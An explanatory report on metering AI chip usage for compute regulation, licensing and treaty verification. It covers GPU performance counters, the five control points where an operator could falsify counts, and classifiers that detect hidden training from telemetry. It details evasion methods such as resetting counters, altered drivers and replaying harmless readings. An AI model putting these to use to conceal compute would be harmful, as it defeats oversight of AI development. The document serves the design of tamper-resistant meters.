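# Counting AI Chip Usage: Dedicated Fixed Counters or Existing Performance Monitors

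## What a usage meter on an AI chip is for, and how software could falsify it

An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices). The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, and the largest supplier is the American company NVIDIA. Companies that train large AI models run thousands of these chips together for weeks or months. A usage meter would keep a running count of the work each chip has done, much like an electricity meter, and report it to an outside party, such as a regulator or another government.

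The usual unit of that work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that can have fractional parts. GPUs already contain counters that can track this work. Programmers use them to find out why software runs slowly, but the counters were not designed to stop an owner from falsifying the count.

### Why anyone would want the count

The most immediate reason to meter AI chip usage is that legal thresholds depend on training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the developer must then meet extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents, as Ansari explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of twenty proposed mechanisms. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the federal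 government about any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the workshop report by O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025.

Today the developers supply these figures themselves. Under the EU procedure summarised in Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, a developer notifies the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of reaching the threshold and keeps records of how it arrived at the number. The guidelines (European Commission, 2025) allow two methods. A hardware-based estimate typically multiplies the number of chips by how long they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached. An architecture-based estimate uses the model's design to work out how many operations its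 training must have needed. Either may be off by up to 30 percent, so a developer can honestly estimate a figure below the threshold for a model that took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The EU rules on AI models have been enforceable since 2 August 2026, according to Euronews in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, as 高 (2026) reported for Yicai in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. But the office still has no independent way to tell whether a developer's records are right. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked a technical means of checking a reported figure or discovering an unreported run.

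A data-center GPU such as NVIDIA's H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak in the number format common in training. At that rate, one chip would need more than 300 years to reach the 10^25 FLOP threshold, while ten thousand chips running at 40 percent of peak would need about a month. No single chip's meter would show that a developer had crossed the threshold, so a regulator needs to add up the readings from thousands of chips and know that the list of chips is complete.

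Licensing would depend on the meter more than reporting rules would. In the scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a chip works only while it holds a digitally signed licence for a set amount of computation. Once the meter shows that the chip has used that amount, the chip shuts down or slows until its owner obtains another licence. Ansari reports a version from the research organisation RAND that cuts an unlicensed GPU to 1 percent of its performance. Intel has set a commercial precedent by selling processors with features that customers pay to unlock. A developer who understates its compute under a reporting rule has filed a wrong report, which an investigator may later discover, but the owner of a licensed chip whose meter undercounts immediately gets computation that the licence doesn't cover.

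The third use is in agreements between states, where there is the least trust. If two governments agree to limit the training of advanced models, each will want evidence that doesn't depend on the other's honesty. A count also reveals fairly little. O'Gara and colleagues note that counters might be enough for a secure monitoring processor to judge what a chip is doing, and that letting the processor inspect the chip's memory instead carries a greater risk of leaking confidential data.

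Neither the AI Act nor the US federal chip rules in force in December 2026 require a chip to meter its own use. The US rules deal with who has chips and where. Since 19 November 2026, an overseas data center has needed a US licence to supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China (Faisal, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds*, 2026). This limits capacity, which an official can add up from equipment lists without reading anything off a chip. The Chip Security Act, which congressional leaders were attaching to the annual defence bill in early December, would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). It was not yet law, and it is aimed at smuggling.

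NVIDIA said on 30 November that it would, on its own initiative, require newer cloud companies outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, as Martin reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The software uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), so it too checks location. Ansari found in April 2026 that proposals for international treaties were still concepts or in early negotiation, and listed on-chip metering among the mechanisms that still need research and development.

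Even a perfect meter would measure only a chip's work, while the AI Act's threshold applies to a model. The chip's total includes training and everything else the chip did, so somebody would still have to work out which operations belong to which model. Ansari also collects the objections to compute thresholds themselves: better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given capability needs, and a developer can stay under the threshold by training a small model on the outputs of a large one. These objections are weaker against licences, because a licence limits a chip's work whatever the work is for.

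### How a count gets out of the chip

A GPU does its arithmetic in circuits called execution units. Some add and multiply individual numbers. Others, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores, multiply small matrices in a single operation and do most of the arithmetic in training. NVIDIA groups execution units into blocks called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), and a data-center chip has more than a hundred SMs.

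An event is something that a circuit signals, such as an instruction going out to an execution unit or a clock cycle in which a tensor core was busy. A performance counter is a register, a small storage cell that holds one number, which goes up each time a chosen event occurs. On a configurable counter, a switch called a selector determines which event is counted.

Software then has to fetch the count, which usually passes through firmware, the driver, or both before anyone sees it. Firmware, which the vendor writes and signs, runs on small processors inside the GPU. The driver controls the GPU from the host computer, and whoever runs that computer can alter or replace the driver.

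O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can directly control and reset today's performance counters. This suits profiling tools, because a programmer who wants to measure one loop needs to zero the counter first. But a usage meter, like an electricity meter, should not let the people whose usage it records reset it.

### The five control points

Software can change the reported count at five places, called control points. Suppose a GPU trains a model around the clock. Its meter should show how many cycles the tensor cores were busy.

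1. Choice of event. The machine's owner sets the selector to count double-precision instructions, which the training job hardly uses. The counter works perfectly and stays near zero.
2. Start and stop. Software turns the counter on for the first ten minutes of each hour and off for the other fifty, so five sixths of the work never reaches the register.
3. Stored value. One command sets the register back to zero an hour before the monthly reading. Switching the power off does the same if the chip doesn't save its total somewhere permanent.
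4. Sampling schedule. A chip with fewer counters than events to follow can count the events in turn and scale up the partial counts, a practice called time-sharing. If the tensor-core count runs for one millisecond in every ten and software multiplies the result by ten, a job that always waits for data during that millisecond will look idle.
5. Reading path. The register holds the right number, and an altered driver halves it on the way to the log.

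People often propose that the chip sign its count with a secret key so that a reader can verify where the number came from. This helps a great deal with the last control point but does nothing for the other four. O'Gara and colleagues point out that if a cryptographic module's input is corrupt, nobody can trust its output, even if the module processed the input correctly. For example, if software resets the register just before the chip signs it, the signature will be valid but the count will be wrong.

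Software can also cheat without tampering with the meter, a method the list does not cover. If the meter covers only the floating-point units, a program could move matrix multiplication to the integer arithmetic units. The meter would then count floating-point work correctly but understate the chip's total usage.

### Who might want a false count

An ordinary user has an account on somebody else's machine and no administrator rights, and might want to falsify the meter for a reason as minor as keeping a job under a laboratory's quota. Such a user can change only what the driver lets programs change, so a driver that doesn't let programs alter the meter mostly prevents this.

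A cloud tenant who rents GPUs often has administrator rights inside the virtual machine, including over its copy of the driver, which can put several control points within reach. But the provider holds records that the tenant can't edit, and Ansari lists chip-hours, power draw and network use among them. A tenant with something to hide may do better to leave the counters alone and split the work among providers, in which case every meter could be correct. Ansari cites a RAND model in which the training of the language model BLOOM, at 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, is split into 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP each.

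The operator owns or runs the machine, controls all its host software, and has physical access to the hardware. It can use all five control points unless the chip itself blocks them. This is awkward for AI governance because a large developer with its own data centers has the most computation to report and also controls the driver. Ansari expects commercial actors to rely mainly on logical attacks, such as modifying firmware on chips that check signatures poorly. A richer or more determined operator might also corrupt a counter by disturbing the chip's supply voltage at the right instant.

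A state can do all of this and also attack the silicon. A laboratory can use a focused ion beam to cut and reroute the wiring of a finished chip, which puts even a counter with no software settings at risk. Ansari replies that nobody can plausibly do this to thousands of chips one at a time, and that the more serious danger from a state is a flaw planted during design or manufacture, which would appear in every chip of a production run.

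Software attacks get so much attention because they scale easily. To hide half of a training run on 10,000 chips, a developer has to falsify the counts of about 5,000. Editing that many chips under a microscope is impractical, but the developer can install one altered driver on all the servers that hold them in an afternoon.

### Stopping a false count or revealing it

O'Gara and colleagues define tamper-resistant measures as those that raise the cost of tampering beyond the budgets of some relevant attackers. Tamper-evident measures let an inspector detect an attack quickly and cheaply but do not prevent it. These definitions concern physical tampering, but they carry over well to a counter's settings. In this wider sense, a chip that ignores every command to reset its meter is tamper-resistant, and one that obeys but adds one to a permanent count of resets is tamper-evident.

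Whether a meter must prevent tampering or only leave evidence of it depends on how much the cheater minds being caught. O'Gara and colleagues borrow a scale with three groups of attackers: those who spend little and fear discovery, those who spend heavily but still want to avoid it, and those who spend heavily and don't care. Evidence works against the first two groups. Ansari argues that it is also the right standard for states, as in international nuclear inspections, which aim to ensure that violations leave traces. That seems sound for a treaty whose members admit inspectors and care about the consequences. It suits licensing poorly, because the chip has already done the unlicensed work by the time anyone reads the meter, and it doesn't stop a government that has decided to break the agreement openly.

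The designer of a usage meter therefore has to choose where its count comes from. One option is to reuse the performance monitor that GPUs already have and try to close the control points around it. The other is to add fixed counters, each permanently connected to a single event. These would form the core of what O'Gara and colleagues call a secure meter, whose value the user cannot alter or reset except under agreed rules. Ansari rates reuse as the cheapest option, because the silicon already exists, but the weakest against an adversary, because the monitor's designers built it for debugging and left it reachable through firmware interfaces. The argument for new hardware depends largely on whether locking a few settings would fix that weakness.

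## How existing GPU performance monitors work

NVIDIA doesn't publish the circuits of its performance monitors, and the clearest public description of such a circuit comes from a similar research design. To detect attackers who hijack GPU programs, *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) compares a program's event counts with a record of an undisturbed run. The paper tests this method in software with NVIDIA's own counters, then presents ShadowScope+, a monitor that does the comparison on the chip. ShadowScope+ has only been simulated, on a model of a small NVIDIA chip from 2010, but the paper likens its counters to those in NVIDIA's SMs.

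### From a signal in the circuit to a number on the screen

Counting the cycles in which an SM's tensor cores were busy starts with a one-bit signal on a wire. The signal is 1 in any clock cycle when the tensor cores are busy and 0 otherwise. Other parts of the SM drive similar signals on their own wires, which might indicate cache misses or cycles in which a scheduler had nothing to issue.

The wires run to the selectors. ShadowScope+ has eight selectors in each SM, each with eight inputs and one output. Software picks an input by writing a three-bit number to a register that firmware can access. NVIDIA's profiling tools control the selectors on real chips in much the same way.

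Each selector feeds a 32-bit counter that goes up by one in every cycle when the selected wire carries a 1. The counter doesn't record what it is counting, so eight three-bit numbers, 24 bits in all, determine what every count from that SM means.

The counters run for a sampling window, which ends when a cycle counter reaches a limit set by firmware or when the GPU program finishes. The monitor then freezes the eight counters, copies their values and a timestamp into a small buffer, and resets the counters to zero for the next window. Each entry takes 36 bytes (four for the timestamp and four for each counter), and the buffer holds eight entries. A small transfer engine moves the entries to a larger buffer in the GPU's main memory, where software can collect them.

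So the registers in this design never hold a long-running total, and they couldn't, because a 32-bit counter overflows at about 4.3 billion. On a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second, a counter that goes up every cycle overflows in two and a half seconds. A month's total has to be computed in software, by adding up about a million windows for each SM.

Counting itself slows the chip very little. The simulated programs ran 4.6 percent slower on average with ShadowScope+ switched on, but Almusaddar and colleagues attribute most of the slowdown to samples and reference data competing with the programs for the chip's internal connections and memory. A meter that read the counters every two seconds would move much less data.

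The profiling library handles the last step. NVIDIA's is CUPTI, the CUDA Profiling Tools Interface (CUDA is the company's platform for programming GPUs). According to NVIDIA's CUPTI guide, *Usage*, a profiler first calls the library to decode the data in the GPU's buffer and put it, still in an internal format, in a buffer that the profiler has set aside in the host computer's memory. Another call turns the data into named metrics, which the profiler can show as a sum, average, minimum or maximum over all the SMs.

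Real NVIDIA chips also have counters outside the SMs. envytools' *PCOUNTER*, which is based on reverse engineering, describes a separate performance-counter engine in many generations of chips. The first version covered a single clock domain, a part of the chip that runs on one clock. Later versions covered up to eight, and since the GF100 generation the engine has had separate units for the processing clusters and the memory partitions. One older revision cut its counters from 40 bits to 32.

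The eight counters of ShadowScope+ also have a precedent in older hardware. *Why use performance counters?*, a freedesktop.org wiki page about an open-source driver for NVIDIA chips, lists eight counter registers in each SM of several earlier generations. The driver sets up these counters through the same stream of commands that launches the GPU's work, and a small GPU program reads the values back.

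### Why a profiler runs the same program several times

A chip has many more events than counters. Almusaddar and colleagues count 82 events available to profilers on the NVIDIA V100, a data-center GPU from 2017. With eight counters, a profiler would need at least eleven runs to cover them all.

The wiring also restricts which events can be combined. In ShadowScope+, two events that enter the same selector can't be counted together, even if other counters are free. CUPTI has its own grouping rules. On the V100, the team could collect events together only if they came from the same number of places on the chip. The count of executed instructions gives 80 readings, one for each SM, while a count of memory reads gives 16, one for every five SMs, so the two can't be collected together.

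Profilers work around hardware limitations by running the same work more than once. NVIDIA calls each run a pass and explains that some metrics need several. Before the first pass, its library schedules which raw counters to collect in each pass. In NVIDIA's example, three metrics take three passes. The profiler saves the contents of the GPU's memory, runs the program, restores the memory, changes the selectors and runs the program again. When a GPU has too little memory for this, the user restarts the whole application for each pass.

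Replay gives every event a complete count, provided that the program does exactly the same thing each time. NVIDIA warns that the data will be wrong otherwise. That suits a programmer who wants to speed up one function lasting a few milliseconds, but nobody will repeat a month of training to measure it. A usage meter has to count everything in one pass or fall back on time-sharing, which scales up each partial count by a simple formula:

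estimate = count × total time ÷ time enabled

Suppose a counter tracks tensor-core activity for a quarter of a job and reaches 2 billion. The formula gives an estimate of 2 billion × 4 = 8 billion. This is correct if the tensor cores were equally busy throughout the job, but if all their activity fell in the quarter that the counter covered, the true figure is 2 billion and the estimate is four times too high.

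The estimate is generally correct only if the event was as frequent, on average, while the counter was following it as during the rest of the job. Long training runs often come close to this because they repeat the same step many thousands of times, so a schedule of many short turns catches a proportionate share of each phase. But someone who knows the schedule can lower the estimate by doing most of the work while the counter is following other events. If a job produces 8 billion busy cycles and only a tenth of them fall in the quarter of the run that the counter covers, the counter records 0.8 billion and the estimate is 3.2 billion, which hides 60 percent of the work.

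Software has estimated total counts from measurements of part of the chip, as well as from measurements over part of the running time. NVIDIA's *Performance Counters* (2014), part of the manual for an older profiler, describes some counters that cover only a fraction of the chip's hardware units. The profiler estimates the total by assuming that the workload is uniform, and it reports the fraction covered because lower coverage makes the estimate less certain. A program that left the covered units idle would therefore make the whole chip appear idle, even if other units were busy.

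Some tools don't time-share counters. For example, NVIDIA's CUPTI has a mode that samples the performance monitor at intervals and returns an error if the chosen metrics don't fit into a single pass.

How much this limit constrains a usage meter depends on how many events the meter has to count. A meter needs to count only arithmetic, not cache misses or idle schedulers. But the V100 reports tensor-core activity as four separate events, one for each quarter of an SM, and has eight more events for two other kinds of arithmetic unit. A meter that counted all twelve would need more than the eight counters of ShadowScope+, and would leave none for programmers who use the monitor for its original purpose.

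### Profiling counters, data-center metrics and always-on readings

People who propose using the "existing counters" may have any of three things in mind, and these differ in what they measure.

CUPTI gives programs access to the configurable counters described so far, and NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight Compute, presents the same kind of data in a ready-made application. Both are meant for short, detailed studies of individual programs. The interface changes between chip generations, and the older part of CUPTI used in the V100 experiments doesn't work on NVIDIA's Turing chips or anything later, according to NVIDIA's *CUPTI Event API*. The V100's event list and grouping rules are therefore a guide to how such monitors behave, but a meter for current chips would have to start from the newer interface.

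The Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), NVIDIA's tool for people who run many GPUs, comes closest to what a usage meter would do. It reads the same hardware monitors, but it does so continuously, by default about once a second, and never replays anything. Its metrics are averages, such as the share of cycles in which the tensor cores were active. If an operator requests more metrics than the counters can cover at once, DCGM time-shares the counters among them. Profilers need the same hardware, so operators usually have to pause DCGM's profiling metrics before a programmer can run Nsight Compute.

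The NVIDIA Management Library (NVML) supplies the readings that the nvidia-smi command prints: power, temperature, clock speeds, memory in use and "utilization". These readings are always on and visible to ordinary users. But utilization means the share of the last sampling period, a second or less, in which at least one program was running on the GPU. A program that keeps one SM busy and leaves more than a hundred idle can produce a reading of 100 percent. A regulator who took this figure for the share of peak speed would overestimate the FLOP count, possibly by a lot. On recent chips, NVML also reports cumulative energy use, but this total resets to zero when the driver is reloaded.

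### Who may configure the monitor

A profiler can't write to the selectors directly and has to go through the driver. NVIDIA's published driver source code includes commands that let a client (any program connected to the driver) reserve the monitors in the SMs or the chip-wide ones, have the driver perform a list of operations on the hardware's registers, and open a stream that delivers the samples. Other commands change how the chip saves power during a measurement. The code has separate permission flags for memory, administrator and developer profiling.

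NVIDIA describes an older version of the interface in which a client can reserve the monitor for the whole chip or only for its own work, and the request fails if another client already holds the whole chip. Exclusive reservations make sense for profiling, because two tools that kept changing the same selectors would ruin each other's results. They are a weakness for a meter, because an operator could start its own profiler, keep the reservation, and leave the meter with an error instead of a count, without altering any software.

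Until early 2019, ordinary users could do much of this too. That changed after the 2018 paper *Rendered Insecure*, by Naghibijouybari and colleagues, showed how to use the counters to spy on other programs. Two programs sharing a GPU compete for its caches and memory, so the counts one program reads vary with what the other is doing. Almusaddar and colleagues describe similar later work in which researchers monitored the counters while a neural network was being trained and worked out its layers and parameters.

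NVIDIA responded with a security notice in November 2018. Since versions 418.43 on Linux and 419.17 on Windows, installing the driver can turn off ordinary users' access to the counters, and any profiler they start then stops with an error. According to NVIDIA's support page for the error, *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM*, an administrator can get around it by running the profiler with administrator rights, or by restoring everyone's access with one line in a configuration file and, in some cases, a restart.

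Since driver version R610, an administrator can allow a single user or a group to profile either only their own programs or the whole device. Each permission covers every GPU on the machine that the user can already use, and can't be limited to one of them. Administrators can always profile, whatever the settings.

AMD restricts access in a similar way. According to AMD's *Performance Counter Functions*, the function that controls an event counter requires administrator access on the host and doesn't work inside a virtual machine.

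These measures protect one user's secrets from another reasonably well, but they were never meant to protect the count from the person who runs the machine. ShadowScope also assumes that the attacker is a remote user without special rights and that nobody can tamper with the monitor or its data. That is a fair assumption for detecting hijacked programs, since the operator wants the detector to work, but it fails in a scheme that meters the operator's own usage.

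The operator also controls the driver that would enforce any restriction. With every release, NVIDIA publishes the source code for the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system, under licences that allow anyone to change it, as NVIDIA notes in *Kernel Modules*. It also gives advanced users instructions for building this code, and on its recent Blackwell chips it supports only the open version. A determined operator could have patched a closed driver too, but altering the open one only requires editing a file and compiling it. The signed firmware inside the GPU is harder to change, but it offers little protection here because NVIDIA's own profilers work only if the firmware accepts the driver's requests to configure the monitor.

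Confidential computing, which NVIDIA introduced on its GPUs with the H100, does treat the operator as a possible enemy. It is meant to let cloud customers process data that the owner of the machine can't read. The GPU encrypts what it exchanges with the host and blocks the host from its memory. Because performance counters could leak information about the customer's work, the H100 switches them off in this mode. An honest operator who turns on confidential computing therefore gives up the counts that a meter based on the monitor would need. Developers who need to profile can choose a separate mode that works the same way but restores the counters and drops the protections.

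### The five control points on a current data-center GPU

With confidential computing off, which is how most data-center GPUs run, the default settings leave the five control points as follows.

| Control point | User without administrator rights | Operator | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of event | Closed | Open | Pick other metrics, which the driver then sets on the selectors |
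| Start and stop | Closed | Open | Mark where profiling begins and ends, so that work outside the marks goes unrecorded |
| Stored value | Closed | Open | Reset the buffer that holds the results, or reload the driver |
| Sampling schedule | Closed | Open | Change the sampling interval or the order in which events take turns |
| Reading path | Closed | Open | Compile an altered driver, or edit the figures in the host's memory |

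The operator can do all of these without a flaw in the hardware or firmware. The first four are ordinary features of the profiling tools, and NVIDIA documents most of them in its guide to CUPTI. The guide also describes how an operator can lose data by accident. One kind of sampling, which records which instruction an SM has reached, accepts any interval from 32 cycles to 2^31 cycles, or a little over a second. If the interval is too short, the hardware buffer overflows and the GPU drops samples. CUPTI counts the dropped samples, so an inspector could ask about them, but that count reaches the inspector by the same path as the other counts.

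A cloud tenant's access falls between the two columns and depends on the setup. NVIDIA allows profiling of programs in a container, a packaged environment that shares the host's operating system, only if the host's owner permits it, so a tenant using a container is in the position of an ordinary user unless the provider decides otherwise. A tenant who has a whole GPU in a virtual machine and controls its driver can do nearly everything in the operator's column for that GPU.

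NVML's readings are harder to manipulate in one respect, because NVIDIA defines utilization and decides when to measure it, and the operator has no selector to change. But the figure still reaches outsiders through the operator's driver, and a chip's utilization is a very poor measure of how much arithmetic it did.

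## The case for reusing existing monitors

Supporters of reuse argue that it is cheaper and faster than adding dedicated counters, though they don't dispute that an operator can tamper with today's monitors. Millions of data-center GPUs already contain the monitors, so a meter built on them needs little or no new silicon. Software could start collecting readings within months, whereas a new kind of counter is useful only after chip makers have designed it and sold enough chips that contain it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, supports part of this argument. It concludes that existing hardware is enough to verify some international agreements on AI, while others need major investment in new verification equipment.

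### Adding a limit to the counters a chip already has

One version of the idea comes from *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a RAND working paper by Kulp and colleagues on technical safeguards that could exempt advanced chips from US export controls. According to Ansari, the paper notes that the H100 already has counters for FLOPs, instructions, memory accesses, power consumption and traffic over NVLink (which connects GPUs to each other) and PCIe (which connects a GPU to its host computer). It suggests adapting these counters for governance by adding logic that sets maximum values according to the chip's licence.

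Suppose a licence allows one H100 to perform 10^21 FLOP, about a month's work at 40 percent of peak speed. The extra logic would compare the FLOP count with that limit and slow the chip down once the count reached it. The comparison is simple, but it needs a running total, and counters that reset after every sampling window don't keep one. Firmware or new circuits would have to add up the windows and save the total, so that switching the chip off and on doesn't restore the full allowance. If firmware can do this, NVIDIA could in principle add it to chips already in data centers, but if it takes new circuits, the scheme has to wait for a new chip and loses much of its advantage.

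Reporting rules are less demanding. For the EU's hardware-based estimate, the main figure a developer lacks is the share of peak speed its chips reached, and DCGM's tensor-core activity figure is a reasonable stand-in. The EU allows a 30 percent margin of error, so an honest developer could produce a usable estimate this way today.

### Three designs for an on-chip meter

Ansari compares reuse with two designs that need new hardware. In a design by Petrie, the chip maker scatters about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. When the allowance runs out, the block stops a piece of logic that the chip can't work without. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use less than 1 percent of the transistors in an H100. An attacker would have to defeat a great many blocks, but the blocks are exposed, with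 no single protective boundary around them.

Petrie and several colleagues have also proposed a separate "guarantee processor" that would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure, monitor the instructions and data going to and from the AI chip, and track FLOPs. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of scattered blocks, but it is also a single point of failure. Ansari found no published estimate of how much a chip would slow down if all its input and output passed through such a processor.

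Nobody has built either design, which helps the case for reuse. Ansari cites an assessment that on-chip mechanisms have low technological readiness because no working prototype exists. Ansari rates reuse as the cheapest design and the weakest against an adversary, and suggests a hybrid that uses repurposed counters in the near term for domestic regulation where providers cooperate, and guarantee processors for international verification.

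Deciding who counts as cooperative is difficult. A cloud company that meters its customers usually has little to gain from understating their usage, and may bill them for it. A developer that trains models in its own data centers is both the provider and the customer, and has the strongest reason to understate. Being subject to domestic law doesn't make such a developer cooperative in the sense the hybrid plan needs.

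### How much rough readings reveal

The best evidence for reuse comes from readings much cruder than a FLOP count. By the time of Ansari's survey in April 2026, classifiers had recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy from records such as power draw, network traffic and chip activity, but nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against people trying to hide their training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reported such a test two months later.

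They collected nine of NVML's always-on readings once a second: how busy the chip and its memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic to and from the host. Every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 supplies these readings without special setup, and collecting them doesn't measurably slow the GPU's work. None of the readings exposes a model's weights or training data.

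The pair recorded 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a Blackwell-generation data-center GPU. Of these runs, 867 trained a model, 352 performed inference (using a trained model to produce outputs), and 185 did other work, such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

Software cut the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each one, including the average power draw and how regularly it rose and fell. A random forest, a standard method that here combined the results of 400 decision trees, then labelled each window as training or other work. It was 98.2 percent accurate on runs not used to build it. It missed about 1 percent of the training windows and wrongly labelled 3 percent of the others as training.

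The classifier also worked on GPU models it had not been trained on. Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight of the nine models, tested it on the ninth, and repeated this with each model left out in turn. Accuracy was never below 99 percent, so a regulator might not need to retrain the classifier for every new chip.

False alarms would still be a nuisance at scale. If 10,000 GPUs did nothing but inference and the 3 percent rate held, the classifier would flag about 300 of them in any half-minute. An inspector would probably look for chips that stay flagged for hours, or raise the threshold and accept missing some training.

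Rahman and Tajdari explain the result by the number of operations training requires. Inference needs only a forward pass, in which the model turns an input into an output. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how to adjust the model and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Processing the same amount of text therefore takes about three times as much energy in training as in inference. A developer can spread that energy use over time or train less, but can't avoid the energy the backward pass uses.

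To test the classifier against evasion, the two researchers devised ways to disguise training and then retrained the classifier on them, repeating this for five rounds and producing 20 families of disguise. As expected, once the classifier had examples of a family, it caught every case. Withholding one family at a time was a more useful test, since a real evader wouldn't supply examples in advance.

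In that test the classifier detected at least 99.6 percent of the disguised training that ran on several GPUs at once. It missed an average of 6.2 percent of the disguised training on a single GPU, excluding the final round. It did worst in the final round, when the evader could study the inner workings of the previous classifier. It detected 87 percent of one family of disguises from that round and 43 percent of the other.

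The result for several GPUs matters most for governance because frontier training uses thousands of them. It is encouraging, but the largest machine in the experiments had eight. The evaders also worked only in PyTorch, a widely used programming framework, and didn't write their own low-level GPU programs. A company trying to hide a billion-dollar training run could hire people to do that.

Profiling counters give more detail but slow the job much more. Xu and colleagues' Wave (2026) reads 24 of them through Nsight Compute. Rahman and Tajdari report that Wave identified inference workloads with 87 to 93 percent accuracy but added 1,200 to 5,300 percent to the running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours.

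These accuracy figures don't show that the nine rough readings are better, though, because Wave does a different job. The published code, sept-usc's *Wave*, checks claims about a model's size. A cloud customer might want evidence that the provider is running the large model it advertises, not a smaller one. Wave collects the counts from a run and searches for a model below the claimed minimum size that could have produced them. If it finds one, the counts don't support the claim.

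The tests ran on two consumer GPUs and an H100. They set the claimed minimum either 25 percent below the model's real size, where the search should fail, or 25 percent above it, where the search should succeed. A check like this needs counts that closely follow the arithmetic, because a model's dimensions determine how many operations each step takes.

Much of Wave's slowdown probably comes from Nsight Compute's replays, so it doesn't show that the counters themselves are slow to read. A meter that tracked a few arithmetic events in a single pass wouldn't need replays.

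### Recognising a workload and adding up its work

Rahman and Tajdari's 98.2 percent is the accuracy of a classifier that assigns yes-or-no labels, not of a meter that measures usage. The classifier combines many rough signals, so if one is misleading the others can often make up for it. A usage meter has to produce a total, and any error in the count becomes part of that total.

The version of the classifier that Rahman and Tajdari recommend for real use shows how different identifying a chip's work is from measuring the amount. It first decides whether the work is AI and, if so, whether it is training or inference. For the second step, the designers removed the absolute levels of power, memory use and clock speed, leaving only patterns over time. This makes the classifier harder to fool and less dependent on the model of chip, but it also leaves out the kind of information a meter needs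 to determine how much work the chip did.

Suppose the classifier correctly identifies that 10,000 H100s spent 30 days on training. If they averaged 40 percent of peak speed, the total was just over the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. At 30 percent, it was 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. The classifier's output is the same in both cases, and NVML's utilization figure is too crude to distinguish them.

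A regulator who had only exact counts of operations and memory traffic would have trouble telling which counts came from training. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of inference and related non-training work on an H100 and measured how much arithmetic each did per byte moved to or from memory. In 101 of them, the ratio fell within the range typical of training. They deliberately chose difficult cases, so the proportion may be lower in ordinary use.

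If a licence covers all of a chip's work, licensing requires only the chip's total usage. Applying a threshold to trained models also requires knowing which part of that total was training, so the classifier would be useful even alongside a perfect meter.

Existing chips can also supply readings better suited to calculating a total than the nine in the experiment. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes four weeks of monitoring on a working cluster with 208 H100s, with one reading a minute. It compares the utilization figure from nvidia-smi with one from GPM, a part of NVML that takes a sample at the start and end of an interval and calculates what happened in between. The GPM figure had a stronger linear relationship with the chips' power consumption. The nvidia-smi figure comes in whole percentages and relies on sampling,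 while GPM uses counters.

A meter needs readings of the second type, because a counter that runs continuously from one sample to the next leaves no gap in which work can go unrecorded. The Aachen data shows that H100s can provide these readings for weeks in ordinary service. It doesn't show how accurately the readings track FLOPs, because they were compared with power instead.

### Whether firmware can protect the readings

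Rahman and Tajdari state plainly that their result holds only if the readings are genuine. For an operator who controls the machine, they set out what this requires:

- A trusted reading path. The monitoring program must get its values from a source that the operator can't alter, such as a protected part of the GPU's firmware.
- A signed channel. The chip signs the readings with a key rooted in its hardware, and the scheme prevents the operator from sending an old, harmless recording a second time.
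- Attested monitoring software. The verifier needs proof that the right program and classifier are running, because an operator could otherwise install a version that labels everything as inference.

The experiments assumed these protections and didn't test them.

Critics can fairly object that the whole difficulty lies in meeting this condition. An operator can compile a driver that reports any figures it chooses, so it doesn't need any of the 20 disguises. For example, it could record the readings from a week of inference and replay them while it trains a model. The detection rates, whether 98 percent or 43 percent, apply only to operators who cannot use this method, the easiest one.

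The objection is weaker in the cloud. Rahman and Tajdari consider a cloud tenant that controls its own programs but not the host's operating system or the hardware, so the provider can take the readings itself. A provider that wants to know whether its customers are training models could use this classifier now. But if a tenant runs its own copy of the driver, the provider would need a way to take readings without going through that driver.

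Supporters of reuse reply that firmware can meet the condition for operators. Ansari reports that NVIDIA fuses secret keys into each H100 at manufacture, that the chip checks the signature on its firmware when it starts, and that it can issue signed reports of its state. NVIDIA could therefore write firmware that takes the readings inside the GPU and signs them before they reach the driver. An altered driver could block the readings but couldn't change them without invalidating the signature. The regulator would notice if a report failed to arrive.

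This reply works well for the nine NVML readings. They have no selector for the operator to change, so the firmware mostly has to read them on time and sign them. It works less well for an exact total, because the tensor-core counts come from counters that NVIDIA's firmware currently lets the driver configure. Signing such a count would add little assurance unless the firmware also refused the driver's configuration requests, which would mean locking at least some of the monitor's settings.

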